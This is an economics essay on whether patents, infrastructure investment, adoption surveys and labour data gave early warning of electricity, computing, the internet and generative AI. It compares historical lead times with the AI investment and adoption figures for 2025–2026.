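Kelly and colleagues compare the wording of more than nine million patents instead of using citations. They use a five-step method to find patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones.

1. Weight the words. A word counts for more if it appears often in a patent but was rare in earlier patents. "Alternating current" gets a high weight in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 because hardly anyone had used the phrase before.
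2. Compare each pair of patents. The similarity score runs from 0, for no shared terms, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions. Both patents get the word weights that applied at the time of the earlier one, so Tesla's phrase still counts as new when the comparison is with a patent from 1990.
3. Add up the patent's similarity to all patents filed in the previous five years, then do the same for the next ten years.
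4. Divide the later total by the earlier one. A patent with totals of 80 and 20 scores 4. If it had resembled earlier work twice as closely, it would score 2.
5. Subtract the average score for the year, to allow for changes in language, and label the top tenth of all patents since 1840 as breakthroughs. The index is the number of breakthroughs per person each year.

To check the method, Kelly and colleagues listed about 250 famous patents. On average, the method ranked these above 74 percent of all patents, compared with 54 percent for citation counts. Much of that advantage comes from the poor citation records for older patents. Once the yearly averages are removed, the figures are 78 percent for the method and 75 percent for citations. The method also missed some major inventions, ranking pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

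The index rises from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. In data for 1889–1957, when the index is one standard deviation higher, labour productivity grows about 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster over the following decade. For total factor productivity after 1948, the difference is about half a point. In an earlier version of the paper, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018) found no statistically significant link between productivity and a similar index based on citations.

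These are averages over many years, and the lead varied widely. The first wave came about four decades before the productivity surge of the 1920s, and the second started after that surge had begun. Only the third wave had a useful lead, coming about ten years before productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

No one could have used that lead at the time. The score of a patent filed in 1985 depends on patents filed up to 1995, and the patent office would have needed roughly three more years to grant most of those. By then productivity growth had already risen. Patents filed in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, could not be scored the same way until after 2032.

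A shorter window would help. Kelly and colleagues find that even scores based on one year of later patents help predict citations in the years after that. With a five-year window and three years for examination, an analyst could have scored the patents of 1985 by about 1993, leaving a usable lead of perhaps two years. But the analyst would also have had to decide from the first year or two of higher readings that a wave had begun.

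### From patents to earnings calls and job postings

Text can also show when a technology moves from inventors to businesses. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) tracked 29 technologies through patents, job postings and earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. A later version, *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024), extended this to 1,286 technologies.

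Kalyani and colleagues began with two-word phrases in about three million US patents filed between 1976 and 2014. They removed phrases already in use before 1970, kept those that appeared in heavily cited patents, and used Wikipedia to separate technologies from other new terms such as "performance metrics". They dated each phrase's emergence to the first year that had at least 100 patents, weighted by citations, and was followed by five years of growth of 10 percent or more. By this measure, mobile phones emerged in 1985 and machine learning in 1994.

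Their evidence suggests that new technologies take decades to spread from patents to ordinary business. Jobs that mention a new technology are at first concentrated in a few cities. This concentration falls by 18.5 percent in the first ten years after the technology emerges, and at that pace the jobs would take more than 50 years to spread fully across the country. It is harder to measure how long businesses take to first mention a technology, because the earnings calls start in 2002 and the main job data in 2010. By then, a technology that emerged in 1980 was already decades old.

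An analyst can identify the emergence year only after at least seven more years of patents, because it requires five years of later growth in a series that averages each year with the two years on either side. For machine learning, that would have been 2001 at the earliest, still two decades before ChatGPT, but the signal would not have singled out machine learning. Only 276 of the 1,286 technologies came up in more than 100 earnings calls. Nearly four in five therefore met the patent criteria without becoming a common topic among executives, even though the researchers had already restricted the list to phrases from influential patents. The threshold of 100 calls is also low enough that barcode readers and debit cards passed it.

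### AI patents and papers

One burst of AI patents came far too early. Webb, Short and colleagues find in *Some Facts of High-Tech Patenting* that patents on neural networks, the technique behind today's language models, surged in the 1990s and did not pass that level again until long afterwards. Patents on machine learning have grown exponentially since 2010. This second rise began nine years before GPT-2 and twelve before ChatGPT, a useful lead in hindsight. But at the time, anyone who remembered the 1990s had good reason to expect another disappointment.

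There is also no agreed list of AI patents. Four common ways of identifying them produce totals ranging from 54,000 to 595,000, and fewer than 2 percent of the patents found are identified by all four. The trend also depends on the definition used, with two showing growth speeding up since the 2000s and the other two showing a slowdown in the latest years.

Citations to recent AI patents look more promising. According to PPC Land's *generative ai shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, more than 80 percent of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and the citations came from more fields than the patents covered. This is consistent with a general-purpose technology, but the evidence would be stronger if compared with the same figures for other young technologies, because any patent with many citations is likely to have some from outside its own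 field.

Researchers can post a paper online as soon as they finish writing it, without the wait for an examiner that a patent requires. Many AI researchers post on arXiv, a preprint server where moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. Submissions to arXiv have grown for years and surged in 2026.

AI can now do much of the writing, so the number of papers can rise without a matching rise in findings, much as a change in the law can produce more patents without more inventions. A surge like this is therefore weaker evidence of new research than it once would have been, though it is still informative, partly as a sign that researchers are using AI. Weighting papers by citations would not fully solve the problem, because the extra papers add citations too.

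Counting the people who submit papers may work better than counting the papers. Suppose 10,000 researchers start using AI to write, and each goes from one paper a month to two. The number of papers doubles, but the number of submitters stays the same. The number of submitters can also mislead, because AI makes it easier for newcomers to write a first paper.

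## Investment in equipment and infrastructure

Building a power station costs far more than filing a patent, and investors lose money if too few people buy the electricity. Their spending might therefore be a more reliable signal than patents or papers.

Investment by suppliers and investment by users lead the spread of a technology by different amounts. Suppliers build power stations, chip plants and fibre-optic networks, while users buy motors, computers and software. Suppliers usually have to invest first, because a factory can't run electric motors until someone generates the electricity, so they must guess how much users will eventually want.

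### Power stations and factory motors

In *Variations in Secular Patterns*, Ulmer (1960) reconstructed how much American railways and utilities invested. The figures below are annual averages in millions of 1929 dollars. They include spending to replace worn-out equipment but exclude publicly owned electric utilities.

| Decade | Electric utilities | Street and electric railways | Steam railroads |
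|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 10 | 40 | 612 |
| 1890s | 70 | 204 | 468 |
| 1900s | 239 | 286 | 698 |
| 1910s | 304 | 147 | 777 |
| 1920s | 608 | 107 | 760 |

Electric utilities invested seven times as much in the 1890s as in the 1880s, even though investment by steam railroads fell. Net investment, which leaves out replacements, doubled between 1886 and 1890 when averaged over nine years to smooth out booms and slumps. That was four years before electricity's arrival date of 1894 and almost three decades before productivity growth rose. But a nine-year average centred on 1890 needs data up to 1894, so nobody could have calculated it before electricity arrived.

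Much of the early investment also had little to do with factories. *Power Capacity and Production in the United States* (Daugherty, Horton and Davenport, 1928) notes that the first power stations sold electricity for lighting. In the 1890s, street railways, which were switching from horses to electric power, invested almost three times as much as electric utilities did. The railways had stopped expanding by the 1910s and shrank in the 1920s. Investors correctly expected electricity to spread, but they put the most money into a use that soon declined.

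Observers had better data by the 1900s. *Electric Plants in the United States*, a newspaper report on a Census Bureau survey, gives the capacity of power stations as 1.8 million horsepower in 1902 and 4.1 million in 1907. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that factories' adoption of motors stopped accelerating in about 1905, so the doubling of capacity came too late to predict the period of fastest adoption. It did precede the rise in productivity growth by about 12 years, which left a usable lead of about ten years after allowing two or three for publication.

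Utility investment then became a misleading signal. The utilities' plant grew by 262 percent between 1900 and 1910, but by only 45 percent in the following decade, which included the First World War. Someone who relied on this series in 1919 might have concluded that electrification was nearly over, just as productivity growth was about to surge. Utility investment doubled in the 1920s, during the surge rather than before it.

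Electric motors' share of factory power reflected the spread of electricity better than utility investment did in those years. It rose from a tenth in 1904 to just over half in 1919, while utilities were slowing their expansion. Utility investment also excluded the electricity that factories generated for themselves, which was still about a third of industry's electricity around 1926, according to a trade estimate that Daugherty and colleagues cite.

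### Computers and software

For computing, the best long series covers users. Chip plants are a poor guide because their chips also went into radios, watches and cars.

In Jovanovic and Rousseau's data for 1960 to 2003, computers and software never exceeded about 9 percent of the US capital stock, but their share rose faster and faster until about 1997. By 1975, they made up more than 5 percent of capital in six of the 62 sectors, while some other sectors had very little until after 1985.

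Computing's share in the median sector passed one percent in 1971, about 24 years before productivity growth picked up. Electricity passed the same threshold 25 years before its own pickup in productivity growth. The two lead times are very close, but the comparison rests on only two cases and on a threshold that means something different in each.

The later boom in spending gave almost no lead. After adjusting for prices, business investment in information technology grew by about 24 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, when productivity growth also rose. The table shows how many years each signal led each of the three target events, with negative numbers for lags.

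| Signal | Arrival | Full pace of adoption | Rise in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net utility investment doubles (about 1890) | 4 | 15 | 29 |
| Power station capacity doubles (by 1907) | −13 | −2 | 12 |
| Motors supply a tenth of factory power (1904) | −10 | 1 | 15 |
| Computers and software reach one percent in the median sector (1971) | 0 by definition | 26 | about 24 |
| Boom in information technology investment (from 1995) | −24 | 2 | about 0 |

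The series values all equipment at 1996 prices, at which an expensive early computer counts for very little. In the dollars of the time, computers' share would probably have looked larger to an observer in the 1970s, so this signal may have been easier to notice than the series suggests.

### The telecom boom

Telecom companies rushed to build the long-distance fibre-optic networks that the internet needed. Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and attributes both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. The boom began about two years after the internet opened to commerce, too late to signal the internet's arrival.

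Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko's mailing-list summary *off-topic* links this claim to the telecom company WorldCom, its internet subsidiary UUNet and two executives, Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore. His *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecom regulator, as writing that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand.

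Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found much slower growth. Traffic on the main long-distance links in the United States doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but it had doubled only about once a year before then, and it returned to that pace in 1997. They estimated that these links carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000, a 13-fold to 23-fold increase. Doubling every 100 days would have meant an increase of about 25,000-fold.

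Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimates in October 1998, so investors could have known about them well before the crash. But the evidence was weaker than it had been a few years earlier. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the main US network, which had good traffic records. After that, most private carriers kept their figures secret.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error without new data. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, by the end of 2000 it would have reached about 1.5 million bits per second for each of 500 million users, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

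Telecom and fibre investment averaged about 0.8 percent of US GDP between 1996 and 2003, according to the March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout*. That is roughly $80 billion a year at the GDP of the time. Much of the fibre lay unused after the boom, but nobody knows exactly how much. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that carriers often treated data on their networks as confidential, so the industry relied on analysts' estimates.

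Companies also swapped and leased fibre among themselves, so several could count the same route as part of their networks. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the routes that companies owned from those they shared. Hogendorn concludes that too many companies entered the market through swaps and leases, but that they did not overbuild the physical networks.

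Capacity grew faster than traffic on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic grew by 88 percent a year and capacity by 165 percent, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four-fifths. When the network tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend. Some of the spare capacity was useful, because data arrive faster on a link that is mostly empty, so unused fibre is an imperfect measure of how wrong investors were.

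Noam (2006) reports that the telecom industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and that in the crash its shares lost $4 trillion in value and network companies halved their capital investment. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in US history at the time.

Investment spending reflects what investors believe about future demand, and they can be right about the direction of change but wrong about its timing. Suppose a company builds a network for 1,000 times today's traffic. The network will be full in less than three years if traffic doubles every 100 days, but will take ten years to fill if traffic doubles every year. With the slower growth, the company may have to repay its loans long before the network is full.

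The collapse in spending was also a misleading signal of adoption. Telecom companies cut investment because they had built too much and borrowed too heavily, but businesses kept adopting the technology. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's data, the share of computers and software in the capital stock was still rising in 2003.

### Spending that official statistics miss

Equipment is often only a small part of what a firm spends on a new technology. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of computers and uses $4 million of staff time to train people and reorganise their work. Both may pay off for years, but official statistics record the $1 million as investment and the $4 million as ordinary wages, so they miss most of the investment. Measured productivity may also fall at first, because the staff are working on changes that don't count as output. Economists call this effect the productivity J-curve.

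Until 1999, the US national accounts treated most software that businesses bought as a running cost rather than an investment. Jovanovic and Rousseau's series includes both purchased software and programs that firms wrote for themselves, because it uses tables published after the change. An observer in 1995 would have seen much less of the investment in computing in these accounts.

Unpaid work is harder to count. Esposito and Zhang distinguish the time founders spend developing a product from the work of paid employees. If founders draw no wage while developing the product, their work does not appear in payroll data and usually does not appear in investment data either.

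These gaps make users' investment look smaller than it is. Statisticians count construction and equipment, which make up most of the cost of a power station or data centre, but they mostly don't count training and reorganisation, which often benefit users more than equipment does. Recorded investment is therefore a better guide to suppliers' expectations than to what users are doing.

### AI investment in 2025 and 2026

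Official statistics have no separate category for AI investment, so researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI adds up data centre construction, networking equipment and computer spending above its earlier trend.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. The 2015–2022 trend accounts for nearly half of this. Spending rose above that trend in mid-2024, and the excess reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

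The AI boom, whether measured by the total of 2.5 percent of GDP or the extra 1.3 percent, is larger than the telecom boom was on average. The total matches the railway boom, which averaged 2.4 percent between 1865 and 1890 according to Van Nieuwerburgh, but the extra 1.3 percent is closer to the 1.1 percent for electrification between 1905 and 1925. As with electric utilities in the 1890s, AI investment has risen while other investment has weakened. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

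Furman estimates that the extra spending has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The estimate uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to work out what would have happened without the boom, and it covers computers and network equipment as well as construction. The effect is small mainly because imported equipment accounts for about 1 of the 1.3 percentage points, and imports do not add to US output.

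The estimate leaves out any gains from using AI, so it doesn't show whether AI makes workers more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far. High investment with little productivity gain is consistent with the early decades of electricity and computing, but also with a boom that is about to fail.

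Some earlier figures made the boom look far more important to the economy. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. This category includes much more than AI, and the calculation does not subtract imports. Furman also said that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other parts of the economy would have grown more.

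Forecasts of spending are much higher. The September 2026 version of *Financing the AI Buildout* estimates that investment will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, more than in any of the earlier US infrastructure booms it considers. The March draft estimated 2.8 percent. Both figures depend heavily on unbuilt projects, and developers have historically abandoned about a third of planned data centres.

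The financing of AI increasingly resembles that of the telecom boom. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) also describes a shift from paying with cash to borrowing. These five companies have strong credit ratings, unlike many of the telecom companies that failed, but debt still makes mistimed investment more costly.

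Investment data are much less informative about AI's users. Factories bought their own motors, but most firms pay for AI by subscription or by the token, which counts as a running cost rather than investment. IMF (2026) reports that US investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but that figure includes both ordinary office software and data-centre servers. Surveys of use are more helpful. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly but most firms use it lightly or not at all.

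Suppliers have therefore moved well ahead of most users, as electric utilities and fibre companies did. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh argued that shortages of capital, power and equipment were holding AI back more than a lack of demand. Crowe made a similar argument about fibre in 2000 and was wrong. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chip prices are rising, but this does not settle whether Van Nieuwerburgh is right, because a rush to build data centres would raise prices whether or not customers later filled the centres. A better test is how much of the finished capacity customers are using and paying for, much as traffic data were a better test for fibre.

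Building too early could also waste more money this time. Cable laid in 2000 could still carry data a decade later, but about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which may be obsolete within a few years.

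## Early use by firms, workers and households

The number of customers a technology has is a more direct signal than suppliers' spending. Statisticians eventually counted the factories, workers and households that used each technology.

### The historical series

In Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures, electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. These figures rest on estimates for 14 separate years, most of them years of a government census of manufacturers. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, quotes a lower series in which electricity rises from 9 percent of factory horsepower in 1909 to 53 percent in 1929. The two series would be consistent if the lower one left out the electricity that factories generated for themselves, about a third of industry's total. The lower series reaches the halfway point almost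 a decade later.

Computer use is better documented, because the Census Bureau added questions about computers to its monthly household survey in October 1984 and repeated them every few years. The table gives the survey's results as quoted by Goldschlag, Tech Monitor and the Benton Institute's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. It also includes figures from two government publications, NTIA's *The Digital Workplace* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

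| Percent | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using a computer at work | 25 | 37 | 46 | 50 | – | 53 | 56 |
| Households with a computer | 8 | 15 | 23 | 37 | – | 57 | 62 |
| Workers aged 25 and over using the internet at work | – | – | – | 16 | 26 | 42 | 45 |
| Households with internet access | – | – | – | 18 | about 40 | 50 | 55 |

These surveys started too late to give early notice of computing. The first was taken seven years after mass-market personal computers went on sale, when a quarter of workers already used a computer. Results could also be slow to appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its report on the October 2003 survey in August 2005.

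The internet figure of 42 percent for 2001 covers only workers aged 25 and over. Among all workers aged 16 and over, the share was 38 percent in 2001 and reached 42 percent only in 2003, eight years after the internet opened to commerce. Generative AI reached 45 percent seven years after GPT-2, the earlier of its two starting dates, so even by that count it has spread somewhat faster than the internet. However, the AI survey leaves out workers under 18 and over 64, who used the internet least.

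The internet's fastest growth may also partly reflect a change in the wording of a survey question. Internet use among workers aged 25 and over rose by almost 16 percentage points in the 13 months to September 2001, then by only about 3 points in the next 25 months. NTIA notes that the question's wording differed somewhat between rounds.

The order in which technologies spread at work and at home varied. Computers spread first at work, but by 2001 half of households had internet access while only 38 percent of workers used it on the job. Like the internet, AI has been more widely used outside work. In November 2025, about 50 percent of American adults used generative AI outside work and 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

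### Which sectors adopted first

Early use was a better guide to where a technology would spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau ranked sectors by their use of electricity or computers in different years and calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if two rankings are identical and average 0 if they are unrelated.

| Years between rankings | Electricity, from 1889 | Computers and software, from 1961 |
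|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Most sectors that led at the start still led four decades later. This was not inevitable, since the same correlation for steam power fell to 0.26 between 1899 and 1939. Over these intervals, the correlations are lower for computing than for electricity, although Jovanovic and Rousseau describe them as even higher.

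The early rankings were still an incomplete guide to later use. A correlation of 0.56 means the 1961 ranking accounts for less than a third of the variation in the 2001 ranking. The electricity figures cover only 15 sectors, and in 1889 most had hardly any electric motors, so a few early installations could determine a sector's rank. A ranking also can't show how far a technology will spread, because the correlations could have been just as high if every sector had stopped at a tenth of its eventual use.

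NTIA found that between 2000 and 2001, internet use tended to rise by the most percentage points in occupations where it was already most common. By 2001, 67 percent of managers and professionals used the internet at work, compared with 9 percent of machine operators and labourers.

So far, AI has spread across industries in the same order as computing. Allen reports that 63 percent of workers in finance and 62 percent in professional services used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025. In 2003, finance also had the highest rates of computer and internet use among private industries outside farming. This suggests that AI is spreading first through work that people already do on computers. A rapid rise in construction, where only 28 percent of workers used a computer in 2003, would be stronger evidence that AI is useful across many kinds of work than another increase in finance would be.

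Early use also reveals what predictions miss. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that these scores explain 5 to 53 percent of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

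### The logistic curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The standard formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the starting date. Growth is fastest when the share reaches half of K. The ratio of current adopters to future ones, share ÷ (K − share), grows by the same factor every year.

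Suppose 1 percent of firms use a technology in the first year and 2 percent in the second. If the ceiling is 10 percent, the ratio of firms already using it to firms that will adopt it later rises from 1/9 to 2/8, a factor of 2.25. If the ratio grows by the same factor again, 3.6 percent of firms use the technology in the third year. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the factor is about 2.02 and the third-year share is about 4.0 percent.

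| Ceiling | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 14.4 |

A technology that will transform the economy and one that will stay in a niche therefore differ by only 0.4 points in the third year. A random sample of 5,000 firms could miss that difference, because its margin of error at that level is about half a point. Sampling 20,000 firms would not solve this, because errors in the first two readings would still typically shift the third-year forecast by about half a point. The two paths are easy to tell apart by the fifth year, but by then the niche technology is three-quarters of the way to its ceiling.

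The classic example of fitting such curves is Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each American state, and found that the new seed's profitability explained much of the difference between states. The curves fitted well, but they described a transition that had largely happened, since Griliches had about two decades of data and many states were already near their ceilings.

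Hybrid corn also shows that early adoption can be low for reasons unrelated to demand. As Jovanovic and Rousseau note, it was a method of breeding corn for particular places rather than a single product. Farmers in a state might have planted no hybrid seed because they did not want it, or because breeders had not yet developed a variety that grew well there.

A logistic forecast of electricity's spread in factories would have been far too low. Adoption of motors stopped accelerating in about 1905, when they supplied little more than a tenth of factory power. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so this implied a ceiling of roughly a quarter of factory power, less than a third of the level that motors reached by 1929. A pause in adoption can also be misleading, as when household electrification levelled off in 1929 but started rising again a few years later.

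Some technologies remain little used for a long time. Goldschlag notes that only 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot.

### Breadth and depth of use

Adoption figures usually count everyone who uses a technology, however little they do with it. Around 1900, many textile mills replaced their steam engines with electric motors that turned the same shafts and looms. Their power then counted as electric, just as it would in a factory redesigned around electricity, although the redesign mattered far more for output than the change of motor.

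Productivity growth picked up when electric motors supplied about half of factory power, and again when about half of workers used computers. Now 45 percent of workers use AI at work, but this is only weak evidence that another pickup is close. The pattern rests on two cases with different measures of adoption, horsepower for motors and people for computers, and many people who use AI at work use it only lightly.

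The 45 percent figure comes from the quarterly survey behind Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Answers to other questions in the same survey, summarised in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, show that this use is shallow.

| Employed adults, percent | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for work | 33.3 | 45.2 |
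| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| Share of work hours assisted by it | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Workers use AI in about one work hour in sixteen. They estimated the time saved themselves, so that figure is approximate. The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about half over the period, faster than the share of workers using it, so more workers are using AI and the average user is using it for a larger share of their hours.

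Use also varies widely within the same kind of work. Bick and colleagues find that in four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one in six occupations. None of the detailed tasks they studied had an adoption rate above 70 percent. Workers with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, which suggests that people will expand their use as they learn.

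The quarterly series is too noisy to show where this growth will end. Use at work fell from 33.3 to 31.0 percent in late 2024 and did not pass its first reading until the second quarter of 2025. It then rose by 3.4 points in the last quarter of 2025, 2.7 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.8 in the second. If use follows a logistic curve and grew fastest at about 39 percent, it would level off just under 80 percent. But each round includes only about 3,500 employed people, so the margin of error for a quarterly change is more than 2 points, and both the early dip and the recent slowdown may be sampling error.

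### Firms' use of AI and their plans

The Census Bureau has surveyed firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It began these surveys much earlier in the technology's spread than its surveys of computer use, and it runs them more often, but a change in wording means the older and newer results are not directly comparable. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that the share of firms using AI was 10 percent in September under the old question and 17.3 percent in November under the new one.

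Reported AI use rose because firms could now count uses such as marketing and accounting, not because they had suddenly started using AI. Allen finds that reported use rose by 159 percent in manufacturing but only 47 percent in professional services, so analysts cannot join the earlier and later series with a single correction.

Shortly before the new figures replaced the old ones, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the bureau's survey of firms to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". But in the same quarter, the worker survey showed its largest rise so far.

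The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Few other measures of adoption are forward-looking. Goldschlag finds that planned use began to rise faster in August 2024 and actual use did so at the start of 2025. Highfill and Samuels find in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that firms first expected too much growth, then too little, and have recently been close. In late 2025, slightly over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reports. Firms' plans can signal only the next step in adoption, at most half a year ahead.

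### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys taken at about the same time found rates of AI use in the United States ranging from 18 to 78 percent. The second figure below comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the others come from Allen.

| What the survey measures | Date | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32 |
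| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41 |
| Workers whose firms use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78 |

Some of these figures can differ and still all be correct. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, 10 percent of firms use it, but 91 percent of workers have an employer that does. If 400 people at that firm use AI, 40 percent of all workers use it.

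The Census Bureau's own data suggest that such differences in what surveys count explain only part of the disagreement, though Allen thinks they are probably the main reason. Weighting firms by employees raises the bureau's figure from 18 to 32 percent, still far below the executives' 78 percent. The weighted figure is also below the 41 percent of workers who reported using AI themselves, which would be impossible if every firm knew and reported its workers' AI use.

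*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* offers part of the answer. When the bureau asked firms whether their workers used AI for work tasks, firms that together employ 41 percent of workers said yes, including some that had not counted themselves as AI users. Even so, the two surveys would match only if every worker at these firms used AI, so the bureau's survey probably still misses some use. Executives may overstate use, because they face pressure to show that their firms are keeping up.

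The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies instead of asking one general question. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying the European pattern to the United States gave an estimate that 34 percent of firms use AI, twice what the bureau found with its new question. A list may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

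The reported share of workers who use AI also depends on how often they must use it to be counted. In a Gallup poll described in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), 50 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28 percent at least a few times a week and 13 percent daily.

Changes within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, as long as the question stays the same. The New York Fed's survey of firms in its region excludes those that use AI only to search for information. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the bank's blog, reports that AI use among service firms rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025 and 61 percent in 2026. The Census Bureau finds a much lower level of use, but both surveys show rapid growth.

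### Evidence from chat logs

AI companies can observe how customers use their products instead of asking them. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The share in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27 percent in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77 percent of use followed automation patterns like this one, compared with about half on the Claude website and app.

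These figures measure a kind of depth that most surveys miss, since handing over a task is a bigger change than asking for advice. They are also available within weeks. But they cover one company's customers, who may differ from other AI users and whose mix changes over time. Appel and colleagues also used a newer AI model to classify the latest conversations, but the share of delegated tasks still rose significantly when they repeated the analysis with the older model.

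Chat logs are less reliable for identifying which jobs AI affects, because they usually don't record the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that the standard US database lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Lawyers and researchers edit too, but the database treats this as part of drafting a contract or writing up a study. Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources in the tasks people use AI for.

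## Wages, jobs and new firms

Firms that start using a technology may change whom they hire and how much they pay. Governments have counted jobs and wages for longer than they have counted computers or AI users, so labour data might show a transition before anyone surveys the technology. But recessions, schooling and interest rates also affect these figures.

### The pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers

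Economists expect the skill premium, the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers, to widen when a general-purpose technology arrives. New equipment is hard to use at first, and skilled workers usually cope with it better, so employers compete for them. In the American series compiled by Jovanovic and Rousseau, the premium was high from 1890 to 1918, fell until 1924, and rose rapidly after 1978.

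Jovanovic and Rousseau advise caution, because the series joins three different comparisons.

| Years | Groups compared |
|---|---|
| 1870–94 | Skilled and unskilled urban workers |
| 1895–1938 | Clerical workers and production workers in manufacturing |
| 1939–95 | Men with 16 and with 12 years of schooling |

The first join falls between 1894 and 1895, just when electricity arrived by the one-percent rule, so nobody can tell whether electricity or the switch to different groups caused any change in the premium at that point. The premium was already high in 1890, so its high level in the following years doesn't show that electricity raised it.

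The rise after 1978 is better evidence because it falls within a single comparison. But most of the underlying figures are ten years apart, and Jovanovic and Rousseau interpolated between them, so 1978 is an approximate date for the turn.

The premium also depends on how many skilled workers there are. Jovanovic and Rousseau suspect that it would have fallen less between 1918 and 1924 if public higher education had not expanded so quickly. A growing supply of graduates can hide a new technology's effect on the premium, and a rise caused by a shortage of graduates can be mistaken for that effect.

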